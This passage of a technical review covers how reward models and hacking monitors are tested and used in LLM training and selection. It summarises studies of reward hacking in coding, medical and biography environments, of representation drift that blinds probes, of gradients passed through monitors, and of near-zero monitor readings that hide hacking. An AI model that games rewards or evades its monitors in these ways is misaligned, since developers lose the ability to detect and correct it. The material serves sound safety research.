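Selection and training sometimes favour the same scorers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers of similar general quality, with only one answer in each pair meeting a particular user's wishes. They used six reward models both for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Another language model graded how well the results met each user's wishes, from 0 to 1. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

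| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The six reward models rank almost the same in both uses, with only fourth and fifth place swapped. But the choice of reward model matters more for PPO, which made the policy much better with two of them and worse than before with two others, while all six helped as selectors. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the failures more severe.

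Benchmark accuracy correlated only weakly with performance in either use, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six reward models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The benchmark ranked the best model first, but it ranked InternLM2 1.8B last even though that model came second in both uses.

Better benchmark design can improve such predictions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs using 14 reward models and mathematics problems. For each reward model they plotted two best-of-n curves up to n = 1,024, one for its scores and one for the true quality of its picks. The area between the curves, divided by the area under the true-quality curve, measures overoptimisation. This measure predicted PPO results fairly well (r² above 0.7, where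 1 is a perfect fit), even though it was calculated entirely from a policy with fixed weights.

The designs differed widely in how well they predicted it. The weakest, taken from the original RewardBench, paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a language model and had an r² of 0.03. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, and a language model's step-by-step rewrites of them averaged 407, so a reward model could rank many pairs by style alone. Pairing the rewritten solutions with wrong answers from various models gave an r² of 0.82. Using three right and three wrong answers per problem, all from varied models, raised the r² to 0.94.

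How successes are counted also matters. A strict count credits the reward model only if every right answer outscores every wrong one. An average count credits each pair separately, so one misordered pair among the nine loses one-ninth of the credit instead of all of it. Kim and colleagues found that the strict count correlated well with best-of-n results, but the average count correlated better with PPO results. This fits how the two methods use scores, since one overrated answer can be selected every time in best-of-n, while a training update averages over all the answers in a group.

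They also warn against choosing a benchmark only for how well it predicts overoptimisation. The design that best matched PPO results had an r² above 0.83 with those results, while a design that matched overoptimisation more closely reached only 0.74.

### A test for each use

A public benchmark has to serve many policies, so it needs answers from many models. A developer who already has a policy can learn more by testing the scorer on that policy's answers.

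#### Selection

For best-of-n, the most direct test is a plot of true quality against n:

1. Draw a large number of answers, N, from the reference policy for each of a few hundred realistic prompts.
2. Score them all, and get true labels from software tests, people or a much stronger model.
3. Calculate the average true quality of best-of-n for each n up to N.

There is no need to sample again for each n. If the answers are ranked by score, the k-th from the top wins a random subset of size n with probability

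C(N − k, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, the top three answers win with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This also shows which labels matter most. With N = 256 and n = 64, the winner comes from the top 16 more than 99% of the time.

The developer should then choose an n no higher than the hacking threshold, where the curve peaks. The developer can also add a second curve for a perfect selector, which always picks the best of the n answers. If that curve is flat, the policy rarely writes anything better than its usual answer, and a better scorer won't help. If the first curve is still rising at N, the developer cannot rule out a decline at larger n. Testing at large n can require many scorer runs. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 for each reward model.

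This plot does not test a filter, which needs error rates at its chosen threshold.

#### Steering

Guidance most needs accurate scores for unfinished text, which benchmarks of complete answers don't test. To test these scores, the developer can cut some of the policy's answers at several points and list a few likely next tokens at each cut. The policy then finishes the answer many times from each candidate token, and the scorer should predict the average true quality of the results. The developer should compare candidates only with others that follow the same text, because the scorer will influence the choice among those. With fifty endings per candidate, each graded right or wrong, the standard error of the average is up to 0.07, so detecting smaller differences between candidates requires more endings.

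Accurate prefix values do not guarantee that steering works, so the second half of the test is to steer at several strengths and examine the finished answers. An evaluator that played no part in the steering should grade them. The developer should also check fluency, length and performance on prompts that need no steering, since a strength that fixes one behaviour may damage others.

When steering changes activations, a random vector of the same length is a useful control. In the grid experiment by Poupart and colleagues, the random vector did as well as a classifier's gradient.

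#### Training

Before training, the developer can sample about eight answers from the starting policy for each of several hundred training prompts and have people compare some of the pairs. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs can be very different from its accuracy on a benchmark, as it was for the Pythia reward model trained only on other models' answers.

The developer can compute the reward variance from the same answers. To compare scorers, the developer must first put them on one scale, for example by dividing each scorer's outputs by their standard deviation on a shared set of answers. Otherwise, just multiplying a scorer's outputs by 10 would raise its variance a hundredfold. It also helps to look at how the variance is distributed across prompts, because an average can hide many prompts on which the scores barely differ.

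Variance in scores helps only if it reflects quality. One part of RewardBench 2 checks this with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores far above "green", training will push the policy towards "red" even though both answers are correct.

The last step is a short pilot with the two or three best candidates, starting each time from the same policy and using the same prompts and settings. At regular intervals, a grader that supplies none of the reward should score the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgment before choosing between answers. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were within 0.6 points of each other. The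 reward climbed steadily in training with either model, but regular independent tests showed the policy improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsing with RRM-32B.

The written judgments had already shown signs of a problem. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A typical mismatch would be choosing the kinder reply because it had bullet points, and training can then reinforce the use of bullet points. This check needs written reasons, so it doesn't work for an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

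Training reward is an especially poor guide for comparing runs that start from different policies. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the development of a research assistant, reports that a policy without preliminary fine-tuning earned a higher training reward but did worse on the final tests. Among runs from the same starting policy, the reward and the final results usually rose together.

A pilot can also be too short. A scorer with high variance and mediocre accuracy may lead at first and fall behind later, as the proxies did against the true reward in the Pythia experiment. The pilot should continue until the independent grades level off or start to fall. The developer can then repeat the accuracy test on answers from the newly trained policy. If accuracy has dropped a lot since the start, the scorer needs fresh labels before a longer run. The same check is worthwhile for a monitor that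 supplies a training penalty, even if it was accurate on a fixed dataset.

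## Penalising bad behaviour that a monitor detects during training

A monitor is a scorer that detects one particular unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a programming test. Developers usually build monitors to filter answers at inference. During training, they can instead subtract a penalty from the reward of each answer the monitor flags. The penalty is meant to stop the behaviour, but earlier studies found that it can leave the behaviour in place and make it harder to detect.

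The effect of using a monitor in training depends on what the training rewards. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe in their reasoning how added information had influenced their answers. All three of their methods generally made the reasoning easier to monitor, including one that based rewards on a monitor's judgments.

The most detailed comparison of ways to penalise bad behaviour is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published in November 2026 by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda.

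### Three environments with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. Each update used 16 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. The researchers ran every experiment with ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. The model wrote no reasoning before it answered, so the monitors could judge only the answer.

| Environment | Intended reward | Loophole |
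|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles | An answer can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer | A wrong answer gets 0.5 points if it agrees with the patient's mistaken suggestion |
| Biographies | Number of facts, share of facts that are true, and quality of writing | The number of facts counts double, so inventing facts raises the reward |

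The policy found all three loopholes without prompting or prior training to hack. With no monitor, all ten coding runs ended in hacking. In the biographies, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

The monitor was either a probe on the policy's activations or a language model judge, usually Qwen3 235B. The probe was trained on separate datasets of deception, sycophancy or hallucination, depending on the environment. The judge's prompt described reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. In the basic design, the threshold was set to target a false-positive rate of 5%, and the penalty for a flagged answer equalled the reward for a correct one, which was 3 points in the coding environment.

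### Accuracy before training predicts little

Most coding runs with these basic penalties still ended in hacking. The final policies trained with the judge's penalty solved slightly more problems than the original model, while those trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer.

To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated other monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The table compares two of these simulated monitors with the real ones, whose figures come from a fixed set of hacking and honest answers.

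| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on deception data | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

The simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of the same or higher accuracy at both suppressing hacking and preserving performance. This was true even of the 70% monitor, which looks worst in the table.

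Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% monitor by comparing expected rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points and has a 90% chance of a 3-point penalty, so its expected reward is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. When hacking typically starts, the policy solves about 35% of the problems it attempts without hacking. If its code always compiles, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average. False alarms reduce this by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points to 1.25, which is still more than the expected reward for hacking.

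With a 70% monitor, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Hacking earns more reward unless the monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the policy can solve. For s = 35%, that threshold is 82.5%. By this measure, the 70% monitor was too inaccurate to make honest attempts the better option, yet it did no worse than the real monitors.

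A judge's initial accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed. On the fixed answers, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

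### Random and systematic errors

A monitor's errors are random if every honest answer is equally likely to be flagged and every hack is equally likely to be missed. They are systematic if these probabilities depend on the content of the answer.

Random errors weaken the penalty without changing what it favours. Let P be the size of the penalty, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. An honest answer loses P × F on average and a hack loses P × R. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so only the difference matters:

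P × (R − F)

For P = 3, the difference is 2.4 points with the 90% monitor and 1.2 with the 70% monitor. At 50% accuracy it is 0, so the policy gets no useful training signal from the monitor. Without a monitor, hacking scores 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95 points higher, so only the 90% monitor makes hacking the lower-scoring option. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the same factor for verifiers, the programs or models that check whether an answer is correct.

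Now suppose that a monitor always catches one kind of hack and always misses another, and that the first kind makes up 90% of hacks at the start. The measured recall is again 90%. But a hack of the first kind earns 0.5 points, while one of the second kind earns 3.5. If each update multiplies the odds of the second kind relative to the first by 1.1, recall falls from 90% to 7% after 50 updates, even though the monitor has not changed. With random errors, no kind of hack earns more than another, so training does not favour any kind.

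*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested this difference by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with errors added to an exact verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage when the errors followed a pattern. This case is the closest parallel to a monitor missing a hack, because in both a bad answer keeps its reward.

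In two of the tests, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly kept calculating properly. With "python", it began to write code and make up the code's output, and so unlearned the arithmetic. When a word earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

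The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Learning could collapse completely even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, learning only levelled off when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but it collapsed when the verifier accepted them on only one side, even though that version had a lower error rate.

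Random errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30% flips, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final result if the number of updates is fixed or a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

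The real monitors in the coding environment had systematic errors. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and three judges not used in training lost 30–34% on the same answers. The probe failed in two stages. Hacking first spread through answers that the probe would have missed from the start. Later, changes in the policy's activations also lowered the probe's scores.

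Wong and colleagues call this change representation drift. To measure it, they ran the same answers through the trained policy and the original model, and compared the probe's scores on the two sets of activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained policy's scores were 0.24 lower on average. The policy had received only an ordinary reward penalty and had no direct access to the probe.

Training a probe on hacks from the same environment helped, but did not always prevent drift. Wong and colleagues built such a probe from the answers of three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, there was no hacking and no drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by −0.32. Few developers could afford to do a large training run twice, using the first only to build a monitor for the second.

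### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

A developer can use a monitor's scores in three main ways. They can apply a graded penalty, which is proportional to the score, or a thresholded penalty, which is the same for every flagged answer. They can also drop flagged answers from the update, so that those answers affect neither the group average nor the policy gradient.

The next table shows the advantages for four answers to one coding problem, with a maximum penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.5. It leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation.

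| Answer | Monitor score | No monitor | Graded penalty | Thresholded penalty | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | +1.50 | +2.25 | +2.25 | +2.00 |
| Wrong, first version | 0.1 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, second version | 0.3 | −1.50 | −1.35 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Hack | 0.9 | +1.50 | −0.15 | −0.75 | None |

Both penalties make the hack less likely. The graded penalty also favours one wrong answer over the other just because its monitor score is lower, so the monitor's scores affect what the policy learns from every answer in the group. Dropping the hack removes the reward for hacking without penalising it, and doesn't train the policy to lower its monitor scores.

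The experiments showed the same trade-off. Wong and colleagues measured the strength of the monitor's signal as the average penalty divided by the other rewards over the first 20 updates. Stronger signals correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also with somewhat more drift in the probe's scores (0.24 in magnitude). Penalties with a low weight or low recall did not stop hacking at all. With a graded probe penalty at double weight, 40% of runs broke down, and the policy gave only wrong answers.

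Dropping the answers that the probe flagged prevented drift completely. Some runs still ended in hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged answers had no advantage with judges.

Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack from the training data, but four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong, so correct solutions that replaced the function stayed in the data and earned the full reward. This reinforced the habit of replacing the function. A monitor used to drop hacks therefore also has to catch behaviour that leads to hacking, which usually means more false alarms.

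Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, obtained better results with penalties. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles where it could read a forbidden file containing the target number. Without a monitor, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Graded penalties based on the model's activations almost stopped it from opening the file, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly reached 96–98%. Dropping the attempts in which it opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

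The difference probably comes from how easy it was to succeed honestly. The target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the policy could learn to earn the full reward without cheating. Wong and colleagues' policy solved only about a third of the coding problems it attempted, so hacking could raise its reward much more. The effect of the penalty also carried over to a new task, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened the file 30% of the time, the model trained without a monitor 99%, and the penalised models at most 0.4%.

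### Passing gradients through the monitor

A probe reads the policy's own activations, so an update can lower its average score in two ways. It can make low-scoring answers more likely, or it can change the activations so that the same answer scores lower. Fel and colleagues separate the two effects:

gradient of the average score = average of s(y) × ∇ ln π(y) + average of ∇ s(y)

Here s(y) is the probe's score for answer y, and both averages are over answers drawn from the policy π. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the change in the weights that would raise the score of a fixed answer fastest. Training uses only the first term if the developer treats the score as a plain number in the reward, and both terms if the developer lets gradients pass through the probe. The second term changes the activations the probe reads without changing the text.

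Passing gradients through the probe damaged it much more. In the arithmetic puzzles, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through its score, and to 87–90% when they did not. The policy had stopped cheating in both cases, so the damage would not have been visible in its answers. A newly trained probe could still detect cheating with 97–98% accuracy.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a similar difference in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They built a monitor from synthetic examples before the model had learned to hack, and kept it fixed while training the model on coding problems with loopholes. When the monitor lowered the reward for flagged tokens and answers, hacking stayed near zero for 720 updates with all three seeds. The model also solved more held-out problems than one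 trained without a monitor. An ordinary linear probe did about as well as their monitor.

After training, known hacks were fed through the policy to check whether the monitor still worked. The monitor detected nearly all of them when the penalty had been applied through the reward, but none when gradients had passed through the monitor.

These results are more encouraging than those of Wong and colleagues, who saw substantial drift even with reward penalties. The studies differ in their models, monitors and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Penalising through the reward is safer than passing gradients through the probe, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe stays accurate.

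Another option is to run the probe on a separate model with fixed weights, which reads the policy's answers as text. Training the policy cannot shift that model's activations, although the policy can still learn to write answers that score low. Fel and colleagues found that this method worked as well as their best alternative on the arithmetic puzzles and produced the highest share of honest solutions on the chess puzzles, at 71% compared with 48–60% for the other methods. The method requires an extra forward pass for every answer.

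### Improved designs

Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared a coding dataset on which the original model solved 20% of problems with one on which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, all the runs on the harder set ended in hacking. On the easier set, 60% did, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems had not merely delayed hacking.

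A possible reason is that GRPO reinforces an early hack less when honest solutions are common. Suppose all the code compiles and a share p of the answers in a group earn the full reward, whether honestly or by hacking. After division by the standard deviation, each of these answers has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 2 if a fifth of the group earns the full reward and 1 if half does.

Wong and colleagues then combined their findings to improve the monitors for medical chat and biographies. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced the hardest training prompts with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and dropped the answers flagged by the probes instead of penalising them. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a monitor.

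| Environment | Improved judge | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | −23.2 points | −22.4 points |
| Biographies | −86.2 points | −9 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The judge did not reduce performance, while the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. In the biographies, the improved judge raised the share of confirmed claims from 11% without a monitor to 32%, still below the 49% reached by training without the loophole.

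The medical probe shows how different a good training threshold can be from a good filter threshold. Its original threshold caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers, and had no effect on hacking. The new threshold caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of honest answers. A filter that blocked almost half of honest answers would be useless in deployment, but dropping honest answers in training mostly wastes computation, as long as enough of them remain to learn from.

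The biography probe remained weak because it did not generalise to the hacks that emerged as the behaviour spread during training. It caught only about 30% of them, compared with 68% of the examples in a fixed dataset. Using easier prompts and dropping flagged answers made its results slightly worse.

All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning. The researchers also knew the loophole in each environment and could label every hack. A larger model might learn more complicated behaviour, and hacks in a commercial training run are likely to be more varied. The improved designs relied on some labelled data from the environments to set thresholds, and a developer may not have such data for an unexpected behaviour. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, although the improved judge came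 close in medical chat.

### A near-zero reading does not show control

One of the coding runs showed no visible hacking, but training still made its monitor worse at detecting hacks. The monitor was a probe with a very low threshold, and at first it flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost nothing, which could have been mistaken for success. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the cases.

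In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (October 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short programs, rewarding it for passing one visible test. They used two hidden tests for each problem to check whether the program really worked. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, usually because it contained the expected answer instead of calculating it.

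Zhou and Tao trained with penalties from three monitors, using each in three runs. One was a probe. The other two cut off the model's reasoning early and had the model answer from that point several times. They gave a high score if the model already gave its eventual answer, because a program that copies the expected answer takes little reasoning to write. One of these two monitors averaged over five cut-off points, and the other used one. All three monitors had passed the same test before training, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. A language-model judge failed that test with 0.505, barely better than chance, so Zhou and Tao did not train with it.

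| Monitor | Reading at the end of training | Hacks in the first run | Hacks in the second run | Hacks in the third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answers, five cut-offs | Median of 0 in every run | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early answers, one cut-off | Median of 0 in every run | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Probe | About 0.000000001 in every run | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The six runs with early-answer monitors all ended with a median monitor score of zero, while hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs that differed only in their random seed had opposite outcomes. The average score was no better an indicator of hacking. Among the three runs with a single cut-off, it was 0.02 in the run with 93% hacking, and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two.

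The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the program, but in training it read a later token, after an added question about whether the answer was truthful. At that position its score was almost zero from the first recorded update, so it provided practically no penalty. This shows that a monitor can pass a test and then fail because of a small change in where it is applied. It is not evidence of how a working probe would have performed.

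Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often each outcome occurs or which monitor is better. The early-answer penalty also made zero scores easy to reach, because it compared each answer only with others in its group. Even in the runs with less hacking, 9–16% of programs were hacks. The main finding needs only a few runs, however, because one low-hacking run and one high-hacking run with the same reading are enough to show that the reading cannot distinguish them.

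The same ambiguity affects any monitor with a threshold. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of answers it flags is

recall × share of answers that are hacks

If a monitor flags 0.9% of answers, it could be catching 90% of hacks when 1% of answers are hacks, or 1% of hacks when 90% of answers are. Recall measured before training cannot distinguish these cases, because training may have changed it. The developer needs to measure hacking independently, as Zhou and Tao did with hidden tests. Without such tests, people can label a random sample of the current policy's answers, including ones the monitor did not flag.

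## Using scorers in training and at inference together

A developer who has trained a policy on a scorer may want to reuse the scorer as a filter. This helps only if the scorer can detect some of the bad answers that remain after training.

### What a filter can catch after training

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers from a policy are bad, and scorer A detects 90 of them. Training on A's scores replaces those 90 with good answers. The remaining 10 are the ones A misses, so using A as a filter at inference catches none of them. A's recall has fallen from 90% to 0%, although A has not changed.

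Scorer B also detects 90 of the original 100 bad answers. If its errors are independent of A's, it catches nine of the 10 that remain. If B also misses half of the answers A missed, it catches only five.

| Use of the scorers | Bad answers that reach users, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A as a filter, without training | 10 |
| Training on A | 10 |
| Training on A, then A as a filter | 10 |
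| Training on A, then an independent B as a filter | 1 |
| Training on A, then a B with half of A's blind spots as a filter | 5 |

B's recall on the original answers is 90% in both of the last two rows, so this figure doesn't show which case applies. The developer needs to measure B's recall on the bad answers that A misses, which is 90% in one case and 50% in the other. Only about 1% of the answers that A passes are bad, so finding 100 bad ones for this measurement means labelling roughly 9,000 answers.

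The example simplifies training in two ways. Real training rarely removes every bad answer that a scorer detects, so A may still catch some of those that remain. But training can also create new kinds of bad answer, especially kinds that A overrates. If training raised the number of bad answers that A misses from 10 to 30, the developer would have done better to use A only as a filter. B's recall on the old answers also wouldn't reliably predict its recall on the new ones.

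Independent scorers are hard to find. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges that played no part in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge that supplied the penalty. The policy had also begun to add reassuring text around its hacks. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks after training without a monitor and in 29% after training with the judge's penalty. This text was only weakly linked to the judge's errors, but it may mislead other language models in the same way. A probe may therefore complement a judge better than a second judge would, as Cunningham and colleagues found for their weapons classifiers.

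### The same probes as reward and selector

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire provide the fullest example of using one scorer in both training and inference. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims) in Gemma 3 12B's long factual answers.

The system has four probes trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One marks which tokens form a claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this is at least 70%, the system prompts the policy, in a separate context, to keep, correct or retract the claim. The other two probes estimate whether a correction or retraction has succeeded, and their scores supply the training reward. The untrained Gemma also checks that each response is readable and specific, so that vague or garbled text gets little reward.

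During training, the policy writes the corrections, but the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the same text. The policy therefore can't raise its score through drift in its own representations.

At inference, the system samples 32 responses to each flagged claim. It takes the action that most of them chose (keep, correct or retract) and returns the highest-scoring response of that type. Running the reward probes on a second copy of Gemma would double the memory needed for model weights, so the researchers also tested them on the trained policy's own activations. With either set of activations, the chosen response properly corrected or retracted about 55% of the detected false claims.

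#### Where the 58% reduction came from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The next table breaks this down, using averages from three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, answers left as written | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted into the answer as the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
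| Successful corrections and retractions counted as resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Inserting the policy's own corrections into an answer reduces hallucinations the most, because the policy then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Without any training, detection and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by 31%. The policy also became slightly more cautious, making about 59 claims per answer instead of 64.

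Inserted corrections can also make answers worse. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction or retraction disrupted the text that followed. In one, the policy was describing a real Supreme Court case when it inserted a statement that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

The last 13 points are a net figure, since the system resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but also withdrew or "corrected" about 0.9 true ones. The original Gemma kept 29–44% of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged, while the trained policy kept almost none. The reward scheme probably caused this, because it gave no reward for keeping a claim.

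#### How the case differs from the worked example

The results for the reward probes partly resemble those for scorer A. Choosing among 32 responses helped the original model much more than the trained one. The table gives the share of detected false claims that the policy properly corrected or retracted when the responses were not inserted into the answer.

| Policy | One response | Best of 32 |
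|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 31% |
| Trained on the reward probes | 52% | 55% |

Selecting samples with the probes added 14 points before training but only 3 after. The probes remained somewhat useful because a selector, unlike a filter, needs only differences between the samples' scores. Selection also increased the share of false claims that the trained policy corrected, rather than just retracted, from 17% to 23%.

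The detection probes behaved quite differently from scorer A, catching 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained policy's. Their scores were never part of the reward, so training did not particularly tend to remove the claims they could detect. The reward applied only to the policy's responses to flagged claims, so the 10-point improvement in its ordinary answers was a side effect. Nothing in the worked example corresponds to the 35 points from inserting corrections.

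Gemini labelled the probes' training data and later graded the answers using the same instructions, so its errors could have affected both the training and the results. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the policy could learn the mistake and get credit for it in the grading. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't replace a separate grader. They also caution that the policy might learn to evade the probes if training continued longer.

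### Training for the selection step

If a developer plans to use best-of-n, the policy's average answer matters less than the best answer it can produce in n attempts. Suppose one policy always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. With one attempt, the first policy solves more problems on average, 50% versus 30%. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, the first still solves 50%, while the second solves 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

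Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the first policy. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, instead train the policy to maximise

average of R(y), over answers y that best-of-n selects from the policy's samples

Here R is the true reward, such as whether the answer is correct, and a separate scorer r makes the selection. One update has four steps:

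1. Sample n answers from the current policy.
2. Let the scorer r choose one.
3. Check the chosen answer and subtract a baseline, the average true reward of selected answers, from its true reward R.
4. Make the answer more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the worked example, training left scorer A's blind spots untouched because A supplied the reward. Here the scorer only selects answers, and the reward comes from elsewhere. If the scorer picks a wrong answer that it overrates, that answer earns no reward and the model becomes less likely to produce it. Training therefore reduces the errors that the scorer would wrongly select at inference, but it needs a reliable source of true rewards.

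With a perfect selector, the objective also changes which problems matter. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Its rate of increase with p is

n × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For n = 32, this is 23 at p = 1%, 1.2 at p = 10% and almost 0 at p = 50%. Training effort shifts towards problems that the policy rarely solves, since 32 attempts are already enough for the others.

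Chow and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemma 2B. Training for selection raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8% when a learned scorer chose among 32 answers, and from 22% to 26% when the model gave a single answer. Ordinary training on the same scorer's output did poorly, probably because of reward hacking.

The selector used in training has to match the one used at inference. Training with the true reward as the selector raised the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer among 32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, but it helped much less when the learned scorer chose the answer at inference. Training with the learned scorer hardly changed that share. It seems to have made good answers easier to select with that scorer without enabling the policy to solve many more problems.

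On the programming benchmark HumanEval, training for selection raised the share of problems solved in 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

#### Work since 2024

Later research has extended the method to other ways of combining answers. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) also covers majority voting, which returns the most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 35% of the time and the next most common answer 10% of the time, the correct answer will usually win a vote among many samples, so raising its probability further has little value. The paper's method concentrates training on problems where the vote is close.

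In a test of this method that fine-tuned Mistral 7B on MATH, training for 64 attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once from 59.8% to 67.6%, but lowered single-answer accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. A developer who sometimes shows users the first answer would have to weigh that loss. With majority voting among 64 answers, the best version reached 26.2%, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The standard errors were about 2 points, so this gain is uncertain.

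*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) generalises further by treating any inference-time method, including soft best-of-n, as a function that maps the trained policy to the one users interact with.

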